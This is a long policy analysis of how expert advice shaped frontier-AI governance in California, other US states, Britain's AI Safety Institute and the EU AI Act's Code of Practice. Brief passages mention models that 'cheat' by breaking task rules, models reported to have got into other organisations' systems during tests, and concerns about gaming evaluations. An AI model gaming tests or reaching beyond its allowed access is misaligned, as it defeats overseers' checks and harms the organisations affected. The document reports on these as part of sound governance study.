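It is much easier to study how advice becomes legal text in California than in Washington. Anyone can compare the report with successive versions of the bill and see that later versions dropped the attorney general's power. Nobody outside government can do this for section 4 of Biden's order, where the best evidence of outside influence is a matching number. Trump's order of June 2026 allows a similar comparison only because somebody leaked the draft.

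The step before that is murkier. The experts received more than 60 comments on their draft, with academia, industry and civil society each supplying at least a quarter, and summarised them without names because the feedback form had promised privacy. The final report put more stress on defining incidents narrowly and on risks from models that companies use internally before release. Both points turn up in the law, which makes large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If a company or a campaign group suggested either change, a reader has no way to tell unless the group published its own comments. (Some did.)

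It is also hard to say how much difference the report made, because its main ideas were already in circulation. Several developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily, and Wiener had wanted compulsory safety protocols since 2024. The report's larger contribution was probably political, by giving Newsom and Wiener a version both could defend. Proving this would take evidence from the governor's office about what Newsom would have signed without the report, which a comparison of texts cannot provide.

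Outsiders will find it even harder to check whether practice follows the law. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. Officials may share the reports with other agencies, but the public gets an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

### Eighteen state reports and their blind spots

Most state advice on AI looks quite different from California's. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) looked for committees that a legislature or governor had set up to study AI. They ran 64 search phrases on Google for each of the 50 states and read the top ten results until they found a committee. They found committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report.

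Several researchers developed a set of codes by reading seven of the reports, chosen at random, and one of them then applied the codes to all 18. They scored each report from zero to two on how fully it discussed the benefits of AI in nine areas, such as health and education, and did the same for the risks. They also compared the risks each report mentioned with those in the AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 research documents.

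The committees wrote more about benefits than risks. On government services, they scored 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks, and on agriculture they mentioned no risks at all. Fifteen of the 18 gave responsible governance as a reason for their work, but many of their proposals were vague or called for further study. Georgia's committee, for instance, urged the state to keep monitoring and updating its laws without saying which ones.

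The gaps are widest on the dangers that dominate debates about frontier models:

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Worse performance for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |

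Some of this difference comes from the method. The database draws on documents written to catalogue risks, whereas a committee might have had a few months to advise on jobs and public services, and Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided. But the two groups also seem to have worried about different things, since the method can't fully explain why the committees raised unequal performance about three times as often as the researchers did.

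The search also missed the most relevant document, the 2025 report by Newsom's experts, because the researchers stopped looking in a state once they had found a committee there. California is represented instead by a 2023 report on generative AI. The finding that no report discussed AI with conflicting goals is therefore true of these 18 reports but not of state advice in general.

Industry was well represented among the people the committees heard. New Jersey's report called for attention to underserved communities, but 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed it came from industry and three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google. A company that appears before a committee doesn't necessarily influence it, and the committee may have called it in mainly to question it. Still, readers can see whom these committees heard, which they could not do for the private briefings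 on the federal testing framework.

### Inside North Carolina's council

Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, from all four of its subcommittees, about the state's AI plan. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Two researchers coded the transcripts with 13 labels of their own, and their agreement scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

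OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed codes for the 49 documents, and people reviewed them. On a random sample, the model agreed with human coders 97 per cent of the time. The final dataset kept all 8,589 of the model's initial labels, so the review evidently reclassified some but removed none. The study's main conclusions rest on the researchers' own reading of what each document legally requires, rather than on these labels. Its 18 reports from other states are the same ones that Migineishvili and colleagues had collected, so agreement between the two studies about those states is not fully independent confirmation.

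Four of the 13 labels concern how advice takes shape, and one of these is reasoning by analogy. A member said that AI reminded them of the conversation about broadband ten years earlier, and others talked about rural residents who could not afford a connection or a laptop. The plan addresses unequal access with training and shared computing power, much as a broadband programme might. The analogy may have suggested those remedies, or members who already cared about access may have chosen an analogy that fitted. Committees elsewhere made grander comparisons. The Illinois committee compared generative AI to electricity and the Massachusetts committee compared it to the space race, which would point a legislator towards rather different policies.

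Trust gets the fullest treatment. "We had to have trust to move forward," one member said, and the plan's opening letter calls the work an investment in public trust. North Carolina policy already requires state agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems and to notify people whom those systems may affect, but it states that it creates no enforceable right. Someone whose benefits claim goes wrong can use the ordinary appeals process, but has no specific right to learn that AI was involved. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that if the inventories and the plan reassure legislators, they may feel less need to create such a right, a danger the researchers call "legitimacy before protection". They have not shown that this is happening, but propose to test it against the plan's own deadlines, beginning with a public feedback system due in December 2026.

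The third label, symbolic policy, covers measures that members considered performative, misdirected or hard to enforce. One member, for example, complained that making companies disclose how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) they use reveals little about energy unless they also disclose where the energy comes from. Members also said commitments were weak because the council could only advise. One said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates."

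The fourth concerns places outside formal politics where officials pick up information and exert influence. Gaikwad and colleagues define this label but give little detail about the places or what happened there, so it is more a lead for other researchers than a finding. Some members' remarks suggest who is likely to be present. One heard from a vendor's representative more often than from constituents, and another said that the council had no community activists or young people. The council published its membership and the minutes of at least two meetings, but neither would record conversations in these places.

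North Carolina's council dealt mainly with the state's own use of AI, and with fraud, jobs, schools and data centres. Very little of the state's material concerns frontier models. Among the documents, the closest to California's SB 53 is a separate bill, Senate Bill 735, which would make developers report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. It went to the Senate's budget committee in March 2025, the day after its sponsors filed it, and was still there in September 2026.

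## The United Kingdom: from a prime minister's advisers to a testing institute

Britain has no equivalent of California's SB 53. In March 2023, its government published a white paper (a statement of intended policy) that left AI to existing regulators. For example, the Information Commissioner would deal with AI's use of personal data, and the medicines regulator would deal with AI in health care. All the regulators would apply shared principles such as fairness and transparency. Ministers thought they might eventually need a law requiring regulators to take account of these principles, but they did not propose one at the time.

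By early November, the same government had researchers testing frontier models, had brought 28 countries together for the first international summit on AI safety, and had made the research team a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It did not respond to the comments it had invited on the white paper until February 2024, three months after it set up the institute, so anyone following British work on frontier models through published policy would have been well behind.

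### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary announced an AI taskforce in April 2023. Officials modelled it on the unit that had handled Britain's Covid vaccines. Besides safety, its initial mission included finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

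On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that after a polite discussion of what AI could do for the economy, Sunak surprised them by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He persuaded each of them to let British officials test new models before release.

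The story about the declaration comes from two unnamed people, but the best-known statement of that kind, from the Center for AI Safety, came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have known it was coming, or the sources may have merged two conversations. The agreement on testing is better documented, because Sunak announced it in a speech on 12 June.

That month, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair. In April he had argued in the Financial Times that companies should slow their race towards "God-like AI". Under him, the taskforce concentrated on safety research. When it became AISI in November, the department kept the work on public services and British AI capabilities.

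Sunak had also announced the summit in June, and appointed two representatives to prepare it. Jonathan Black was a civil servant on leave at Oxford. Matt Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology businesses and invests in them, and chaired the government's agency for high-risk research. Clifford spent about ten weeks in the department, negotiating with companies and other governments.

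Nitarshan Rajkumar, a technical expert who had joined the civil service as a policy adviser in 2022, was much less visible. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported his departure in August 2024. Clifford said that few people deserved more credit for the government's progress on AI, and Hogarth said that Rajkumar had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen. Farewell tributes tend to be generous, but these came from the two men who might have claimed the credit themselves, which suggests that Rajkumar did much of the work.

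Sunak's own role is easier to establish. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter about a job he took after leaving office, calls him "the driving force" behind the summit. Companies and advisers supplied much of the content, but the government had just chosen to leave AI to its regulators and would probably not have moved so fast if the prime minister had not wanted it to.

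### What made a testing body possible

Hogarth reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary, so the taskforce could get decisions quickly. Public accounts mention no department that tried to block it, though serving officials were unlikely to volunteer such a story. The taskforce also included a possible rival, since the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on its advisory board. Three years later in Washington, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were still fighting over who should test models.

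Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technologies, told MPs that the taskforce had £100 million for two financial years. The government promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

Officials used some of the money to hire researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and universities, people whom the civil service rarely attracts. They advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, far above normal civil service pay but well below what the companies offered. Mian admitted that he and his colleagues had sometimes worried that nobody suitable would come. He thought people came partly because they agreed that the industry should not be "marking its own homework".

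None of this would have been much use without access to the models, and the companies had agreed only to "early or priority access". The companies and the government had negotiated that wording but not the technical details. According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the phrase meant when Sunak announced it.

The government asked for the models' weights, which would have allowed a much deeper examination than a chat interface. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and giving them to one government would have made it hard to refuse others. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately conceded that they should never have made it.

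The remaining problem was that AISI would be testing models on their makers' own computers. A company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of AISI's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type in classified information. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, explained that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives expert help with one can do the same with the other.

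The arrangement worked well enough for AISI to test 16 models by November 2024, including at least three before release: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini Ultra. But AISI often withheld its results and did not say whether the companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Irving acknowledged that its tests could find dangers but not rule them out, and that a purely voluntary system gave AISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

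### Clifford's case for urgency

Clifford and Mian appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023, six days after the summit and two days before Clifford's appointment ended. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), is the fullest public account of how the government chose its priorities, although both men had reason to defend the summit as a success.

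Clifford started with the cost of training models. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, which it finished in the summer of 2022. He expected OpenAI and its rivals to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. More investment reliably produced more capable models, but not even their makers could predict what a particular model would be able to do, and almost anyone would be able to use it. Sunak had therefore decided to act during what Clifford called "the calm before the storm".

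He gave two reasons why the companies could not do all the testing themselves. They did not know enough about the most serious biological and cyber threats, which governments keep secret. They would also face more pressure to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but it had no serious competitor then, and each month of testing delays a product's sales.

Clifford's predicted date was probably too early, since the models that most alarmed governments arrived in 2026. But Anthropic's Mythos was close to what he had described, and by then Britain had been testing models for more than two years.

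He also testified that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. They ended up with two more summits, a scientific report for the next one, and a declaration signed by all 28 countries, including the United States and China. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French start-up Mistral, also agreed to government testing of their next models. China took part in the ministers' discussions on both days, but the organisers had decided early on to keep it out of the session on testing.

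When an MP asked whether the companies were bound by what they had signed, Clifford replied that in theory they could "walk away from it tomorrow". He also told the committee that the government had not asked "at this stage for full model weights" because the testers did not need them. This is hard to reconcile with TIME's report that the government had asked for them and been refused, though he may have meant only that it was no longer asking. Either way, his answer would have given the MPs the impression that the government had chosen to limit its own access.

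### The charge that a small network set the agenda

Shortly before the summit, Byline Times published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation in which The Citizens, a journalistic nonprofit, argued that the taskforce's members were too close to the industry and to effective altruism. Hassabis had invested in Clifford's company in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022, and the government quoted his praise for the summit when announcing it. Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the advisory board, had founded a research centre in Montreal that received millions of dollars from Google. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's first researchers, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist funders. Paul Christiano, another adviser, had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and an organisation he founded was one of the taskforce's partners.

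The article also claimed that these people had steered the government towards speculative dangers and away from harms AI was already causing. It argued that this focus suited the large companies because it drew attention away from their current conduct and would help them keep out competitors.

The ties are well documented, but the article does not identify any decision that they changed. Hassabis also had conflicting interests, since he stood to gain from a friendly government but had to submit his models for testing. Because the scheme imposed no legal duties on anyone, it is hard to see how it could have kept out smaller competitors, as a licensing law might.

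The government's published response to concerns about conflicts of interest mostly described procedures. Hogarth had to identify and deal with any actual or apparent conflict between his interests and his public role. Other appointments had to comply with the department's conflict-of-interest policy, and members would face the usual restrictions on new jobs when they left. The department did not answer when The Citizens asked what this meant in practice, or whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Outsiders could not check whether the rules worked without a public record of the interests each person had sold and the discussions they had stayed out of.

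In September 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments applied these rules to Sunak when it cleared him to become a paid adviser to Anthropic. It found no sign that he had made decisions in office in the hope of a job there. He had met the company only in groups, including at the meeting on 24 May 2023, and he said he would give his pay to charity. The committee still worried that the company might seem to be buying influence. For two years after he left office, he could not lobby or approach the government on Anthropic's behalf, and he could advise the company only on strategy, economics and geopolitics. Those limits expired in July 2026, but the ban on using privileged information is permanent.

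Clifford rejected the charge of "regulatory capture" before the committee. He argued that companies that build something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny, and that small businesses could use AI with more confidence if somebody had tested the underlying models. Mian said that reporters had "massively oversold" the conflict between future and present risks. Bias had been on the summit's agenda, and AISI's researchers had demonstrated there that a model gave less ambitious advice to someone who seemed to be working class. AISI's founding paper also listed social harms among its four priorities for testing.

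The committee's chair, Greg Clark, was not satisfied. He pointed out that public bodies had filed only six reports under a voluntary standard for disclosing their use of algorithms, more than a year after it began, and that the white paper had not mentioned the standard. An election was expected the following year, and Mian could not say whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with faked videos of politicians. He confirmed that the government had abolished the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and said the members' terms had simply ended. Clark replied that it was normal to replace members when their terms ended.

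These exchanges are better evidence of neglect than anything in the Byline Times article, but most of the neglect started before the network had much influence. The white paper had left present harms to the existing regulators in March, before Hogarth's appointment and the Downing Street meeting. In November, the government again declined to propose a law, although the committee had recommended one. The advisers' influence accounts for what Sunak added to British policy much better than for what was missing from it. They may still have made the omissions harder to fix, since he and the technology secretary spent time on the summit that they could have spent on something else.

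Two outside assessments disagree mainly about whether that was a good use of their attention. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) found that Britain had changed its approach because of a perceived crisis, which people described as a threat to humanity. Cheung sees the ability to set the agenda in this way as a distinct form of power. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, defended it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He thought the alternative was no meeting at all, rather than a better one.

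But Martin had reservations about the talk of extinction. He wrote that governments had spent years preparing for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. He is worth listening to as a veteran of that period, though he was writing for the school where Black was a fellow.

### Who gets a hearing: Powell and McKelvey on consultations

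The summit was by invitation only, and critics complained that few civil society groups were invited. Alison Powell of the London School of Economics and Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University in Montreal have both spent years advising governments on technology. In *AI policymaking as drama* (2024), they use that experience to ask what such consultations are for. They compare policymaking to a play in which the scene keeps changing and experts are heard only if their subject fits the current scene.

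In the mid-2010s, British officials and companies wanted statements of ethical principle. Around 2020 they became more interested in technical subjects such as auditing, and by 2023 attention had moved to risk, and then to safety. One of the two researchers had worked on JUST AI, a project at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London that studied racial justice, AI's environmental impact and disabled people's right to refuse AI systems. The project drew large audiences but had little effect on policy at the time. Environmental impact became a policy subject about a year after the project closed, but the right to refuse has remained marginal.

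Their best-documented example is Canadian. In 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible for Canada's AI bill, told a parliamentary committee that his government had held more than 300 meetings or consultations about it. Andrew Clement, a technology researcher, obtained the list. Most of the meetings were with industry and took place after the government had introduced the bill. One of the two researchers found their name on the list, for what had seemed at the time to be a friendly chat.

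They also describe the roles academics can play, from the paid consultant to the "policy operator", who turns public standing into influence. Bengio is their main example. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, then another urging Canada's parliament to pass the bill quickly. Champagne cited the first letter in his speech. Bengio was also advising the British taskforce that year, and Sunak's government chose him to lead the scientific report the summit commissioned.

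Powell and McKelvey did not interview officials or compare submissions with the resulting policy, and they admit that a "proper academic" would have. They were also disappointed participants, and they mention that the summit's organisers did not invite them. Their study therefore cannot show that a different guest list would have produced a different policy. The Canadian list is more useful because it shows that a count of meetings says little about influence unless one knows who attended and whether the text could still change.

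### A new government and a new name

Sunak lost the general election of July 2024 to Keir Starmer's Labour Party, and Rajkumar left the civil service the following month. The advisers' network survived their departure. Hogarth was still chairing the institute in January 2025, when the new government published an AI Opportunities Action Plan that Clifford had written for it. Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak in 2023, appeared before Starmer's cabinet in November 2024, according to *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026). Access that survives a change of party probably depends more on expertise and business importance than on personal loyalty.

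In February 2025, the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa sees this as part of a sharp turn towards American priorities, which also led Britain to join the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at that month's Paris summit. The institute's public pages dropped references to unequal outcomes and public accountability, and replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience". The technology secretary questioned whether its staff should study bias or freedom of expression.

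The institute still deals with more than attacks by outsiders, although Rachovitsa concludes that it now deals only with security in that sense. In July 2025, it started an international research project on safeguarding AI development with partners including Anthropic, Amazon and a Canadian government body. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) also describes research the institute has published on models that "cheat" by breaking the rules of a task, which involves no outside attacker. The institute's work on frontier models seems to have changed fairly little under the new name. Its work on bias lost the most, although Clifford and Mian had cited it to show that the institute cared about present harms.

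In the month the institute was renamed, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its Claude models could improve public services. The agreement also covered research with the institute. Britain was therefore testing the products of a company it also wanted as a supplier. TIME had already noted that ministers wanted AI companies to invest in the country and had reason not to antagonise them.

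An even bigger weakness of voluntary access appeared in 2026, when the Trump administration prevented testing bodies outside the United States from examining American frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that testing had resumed, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interruption showed that Sunak's agreement depended on Washington's goodwill as well as that of the three companies, even for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

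### The frontier AI bill that never came

Labour had promised before the election to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Such a law could have replaced the institute's voluntary agreements with a legal right to information. By September 2026, the government had not introduced one, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress towards one under Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister.

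Pressure for a law grew that summer after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaigning nonprofit ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI. The bill's definition covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can displace or get around the human authorities. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support, so Sobel's mattered mainly as a way to put pressure on ministers. ControlAI's authorship of the full text is public, whereas nobody has been able to establish that RAND wrote the full text of Biden's order.

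Narayan promised in his October speech to legislate "wherever necessary". He proposed amending a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament so that organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. The reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident.

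MPs asked for much more in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models and of any power to stop a dangerous one. The committee wanted a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training and forbid a release. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the plan, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

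The committee's plan would keep the institute much as Sunak's government had designed it. The institute's founding paper said it was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. This limited role probably helped it survive under three prime ministers. Companies could work with it without accepting a duty, and ministers could point to it when people asked what they were doing about AI. Taylor (2026) notes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that it also keeps Britain in touch with the countries that build the most powerful systems. Nobody with the power to close the institute had a strong reason to, even though no law required the government to keep it open.

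The same qualities made it easier for successive governments to put off legislation. Without a testing institute, ministers would have found it harder to tell Parliament in 2024 or 2025 that Britain was already dealing with frontier models. Governments normally answer a committee's report within two months, so Burnham's ministers should respond to the call for a bill by mid-January 2027.

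## The European Union: negotiating and applying the rules for general-purpose models

The European Union already has most of the powers that British MPs asked for in November 2026. Since 2 August 2026, its officials have been able to demand information from the developers of the most capable models, test the models, restrict their sale and fine the developers. These powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Its term for frontier models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

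The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, amend the proposal and must agree on the same text before it becomes law. National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

The Office is part of the Commission's digital department, not an independent regulator. When it opened in February 2024, the Commission planned to give it about 100 staff, including 20 transferred from that department, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*. Roberto Viola, the head of the department, told an industry audience that the Office was there to exercise power, though he called penalties an extreme scenario.

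### How a trilogue works

Parliament and the Council usually settle their differences in trilogues, closed meetings that the EU treaties do not mention. Each side first adopts its own position. A few members of Parliament then negotiate with officials from the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency. Commission officials also attend, in theory to help the two sides agree, but they often pursue their own aims.

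The negotiators work from a table with four columns. The first three give the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the Council, and the fourth is for compromises. Officials and political advisers settle most points in technical meetings and leave the hardest to the politicians. Until there is a deal on the whole text, either side can reopen a settled point and trade it for something else. Parliament and the Council then vote on the result but rarely change it.

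Outsiders can read the opening positions, which they cannot do in an American interagency process. They learn much less about the concessions that follow, partly because the negotiators keep no joint minutes. The EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that the institutions could not routinely withhold the fourth column of the negotiating document, which records proposed compromises, but people who ask for it often wait months, and the talks may be over by then.

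### The fight over foundation models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use, with strict rules for risky uses such as hiring. It had no specific rules for models that could do many things, a gap exposed by ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). Parliament wanted duties for the makers of all "foundation models", the usual term at the time. By the autumn, its negotiators and the Spanish presidency favoured a stricter tier for the most powerful models, with adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards, according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

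Around 10 November, the talks nearly collapsed because France, Germany and Italy had come out against binding rules for foundation models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Parliament's team reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have given the law a 10 per cent chance at most.

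The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they proposed no sanctions at first. Other governments could not easily ignore them, because the three needed only one more ally to block the Act. A law normally needs the support of states with 65 per cent of the EU's population, and these three have nearly half of that population.

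France and Germany each had a company to protect. The German government strongly supported Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. Fortune (2023) reported that Cédric O, a co-founder of the French start-up Mistral and close ally of President Macron, was leading the company's lobbying. He had been France's digital minister until 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales".

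The companies certainly had access to their governments, and both governments took the position the companies wanted. But both were already keen to build up a national AI industry, so ministers may have needed little persuading. Italy took the same position without having a comparable company.

American companies had been lobbying for longer. Corporate Europe Observatory studied their efforts in two earlier reports. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) drew on interviews with about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts, and on official data and documents obtained from the EU institutions and Sweden's mission in Brussels. It found that companies had tried to keep general-purpose systems out of the law altogether. *Byte by byte* (2023) used internal documents and data on meetings to follow the last stage of the talks. By the group's count, 78 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings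 on AI in 2023 were with business. The reports are good evidence of who had access to officials, but weaker evidence about the final bargain, because the interviews took place months before the November crisis.

On 21 November, negotiators discussed a compromise that TIME described as a setback for Parliament. They reached a deal in early December after a session of about 36 hours. Under the Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document how the model works and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

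The law presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order that autumn. The Commission can add other models with similar capabilities. When the negotiators agreed on the number, OpenAI's GPT-4 was probably one of very few models above it, and neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha was known to have trained one.

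The three governments therefore lost the argument over whether the duties should be binding, but they got a threshold that their companies could accept for a while. They also seem to have influenced how the EU would work out the details. The Act relies on "codes of practice", which neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed before the trilogue and which probably came from the joint paper. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told Le Monde that the final law was "perfectly manageable for us".

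### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The Act requires developers to evaluate risky models but gives little detail on what a good evaluation is. A code explaining this was due by 2 May 2025, nine months after the law came into force. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that sign can show more easily that they are obeying the law. Others must prove it by other means and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

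The Office appointed 13 unpaid experts to write the code. According to an opinion article in Euronews (2024), it borrowed the idea from the EU's code on disinformation, which got an independent academic as chair after a disappointing first version. The experts led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and how companies govern themselves.

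Several of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs had advised other governments. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists Yoshua Bengio, an adviser to Britain's AI taskforce, as chair of the group on technical safeguards. His vice-chairs included Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had just left the British civil service. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of the governance group. Rishi Bommasani, who would soon lead the writing of California's report, was a vice-chair of the transparency group. Most of the 13 worked for institutions outside the EU. The same small group of specialists was thus helping to write rules on both sides of the Atlantic, although the EU drafts carried their names.

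Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting online on 30 September 2024. The chairs then published three drafts before the final version, collecting comments and holding meetings after each one. The process was fast. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the second came out three weeks later. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not got to them yet.

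Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought the feedback was working reasonably well but that the chairs had "an insane schedule" (Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). By the end, the European Commission counted more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

The chairs wrote the drafts, but the AI Office had selected them, wrote the consultation questions and gave them legal advice. It also reserved one sensitive document for its own staff to write, the template on which developers summarise their training data. The chairs had to promise not to reveal details of the drafting before July 2030 without the Office's permission, so although anyone can compare the drafts, most of the people who know why a passage changed cannot explain it.

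### One clause in four versions

The rule on independent evaluation shows what the comparison can reveal. It decides whether a developer may mark its own homework.

| Version | Independent evaluation of models with systemic risk |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient" expert testing before release, for example by the AI Office or a suitable outside body, and access for independent researchers afterwards |
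| Second draft, December 2024 | Outside evaluators, who need not be EU citizens, get enough time, engineering help and computing power |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Developers can avoid outside assessment if they have enough expertise themselves or if the model resembles one already found safe |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Outside evaluation required, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one |

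The chairs already had doubts about outside testing in the first draft, where they asked participants when it might be unnecessary or even counterproductive, and who could do it while the industry was so young. Companies also raised a legal objection, because recital 114 in the Act's explanatory introduction mentions internal and external testing as alternatives. They further argued that there were few competent evaluators and no agreed way to tell whether their tests were valid.

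The third draft gave the companies much of what they wanted. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, complained that it left developers a lot of room to exempt themselves. In the last round of drafting, interface, a Berlin think tank, proposed a compromise in which outside assessment would be the default and a developer could skip it only after searching for an assessor for four weeks without success.

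The final Code is close to that. It drops the exemption for in-house expertise and requires signatories to ensure that independent external evaluators test their models, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers are excused if they cannot find an evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

This match is about as good as the one between Alstott's testimony and Biden's order, and it has the same weakness, because interface may have known what the chairs were already considering. Whoever suggested it, the clause became stricter between March and July, while American companies and the US government were pressing for a weaker Code. California's legislators dropped the same idea from SB 53 a few weeks later.

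### Two complaints about the drafting

Campaigners complained that developers had better access than anyone else. The fullest account is *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory wrote with the German organisation LobbyControl in April 2025, after interviewing insiders and reading confidential lobbying papers. The two groups do not say how many people they interviewed, and those they quote on the process come mostly from civil society and authors' groups. The report is therefore much more informative about how the losing side experienced the process than about how the chairs made their choices.

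Companies that build general-purpose models could attend separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the companies on the reported list, nearly half, were American. Roughly 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to sources, never received the minutes they had been promised. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an app and voted for the ones they liked. They could not unmute themselves or use a chat, but they could react with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up later to find possible allies. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

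Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Industry did make up only about a fifth of participants, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. Both complaints can be accurate, because companies can be outnumbered in meetings where hardly anyone can speak and still influence the drafters by talking to them directly.

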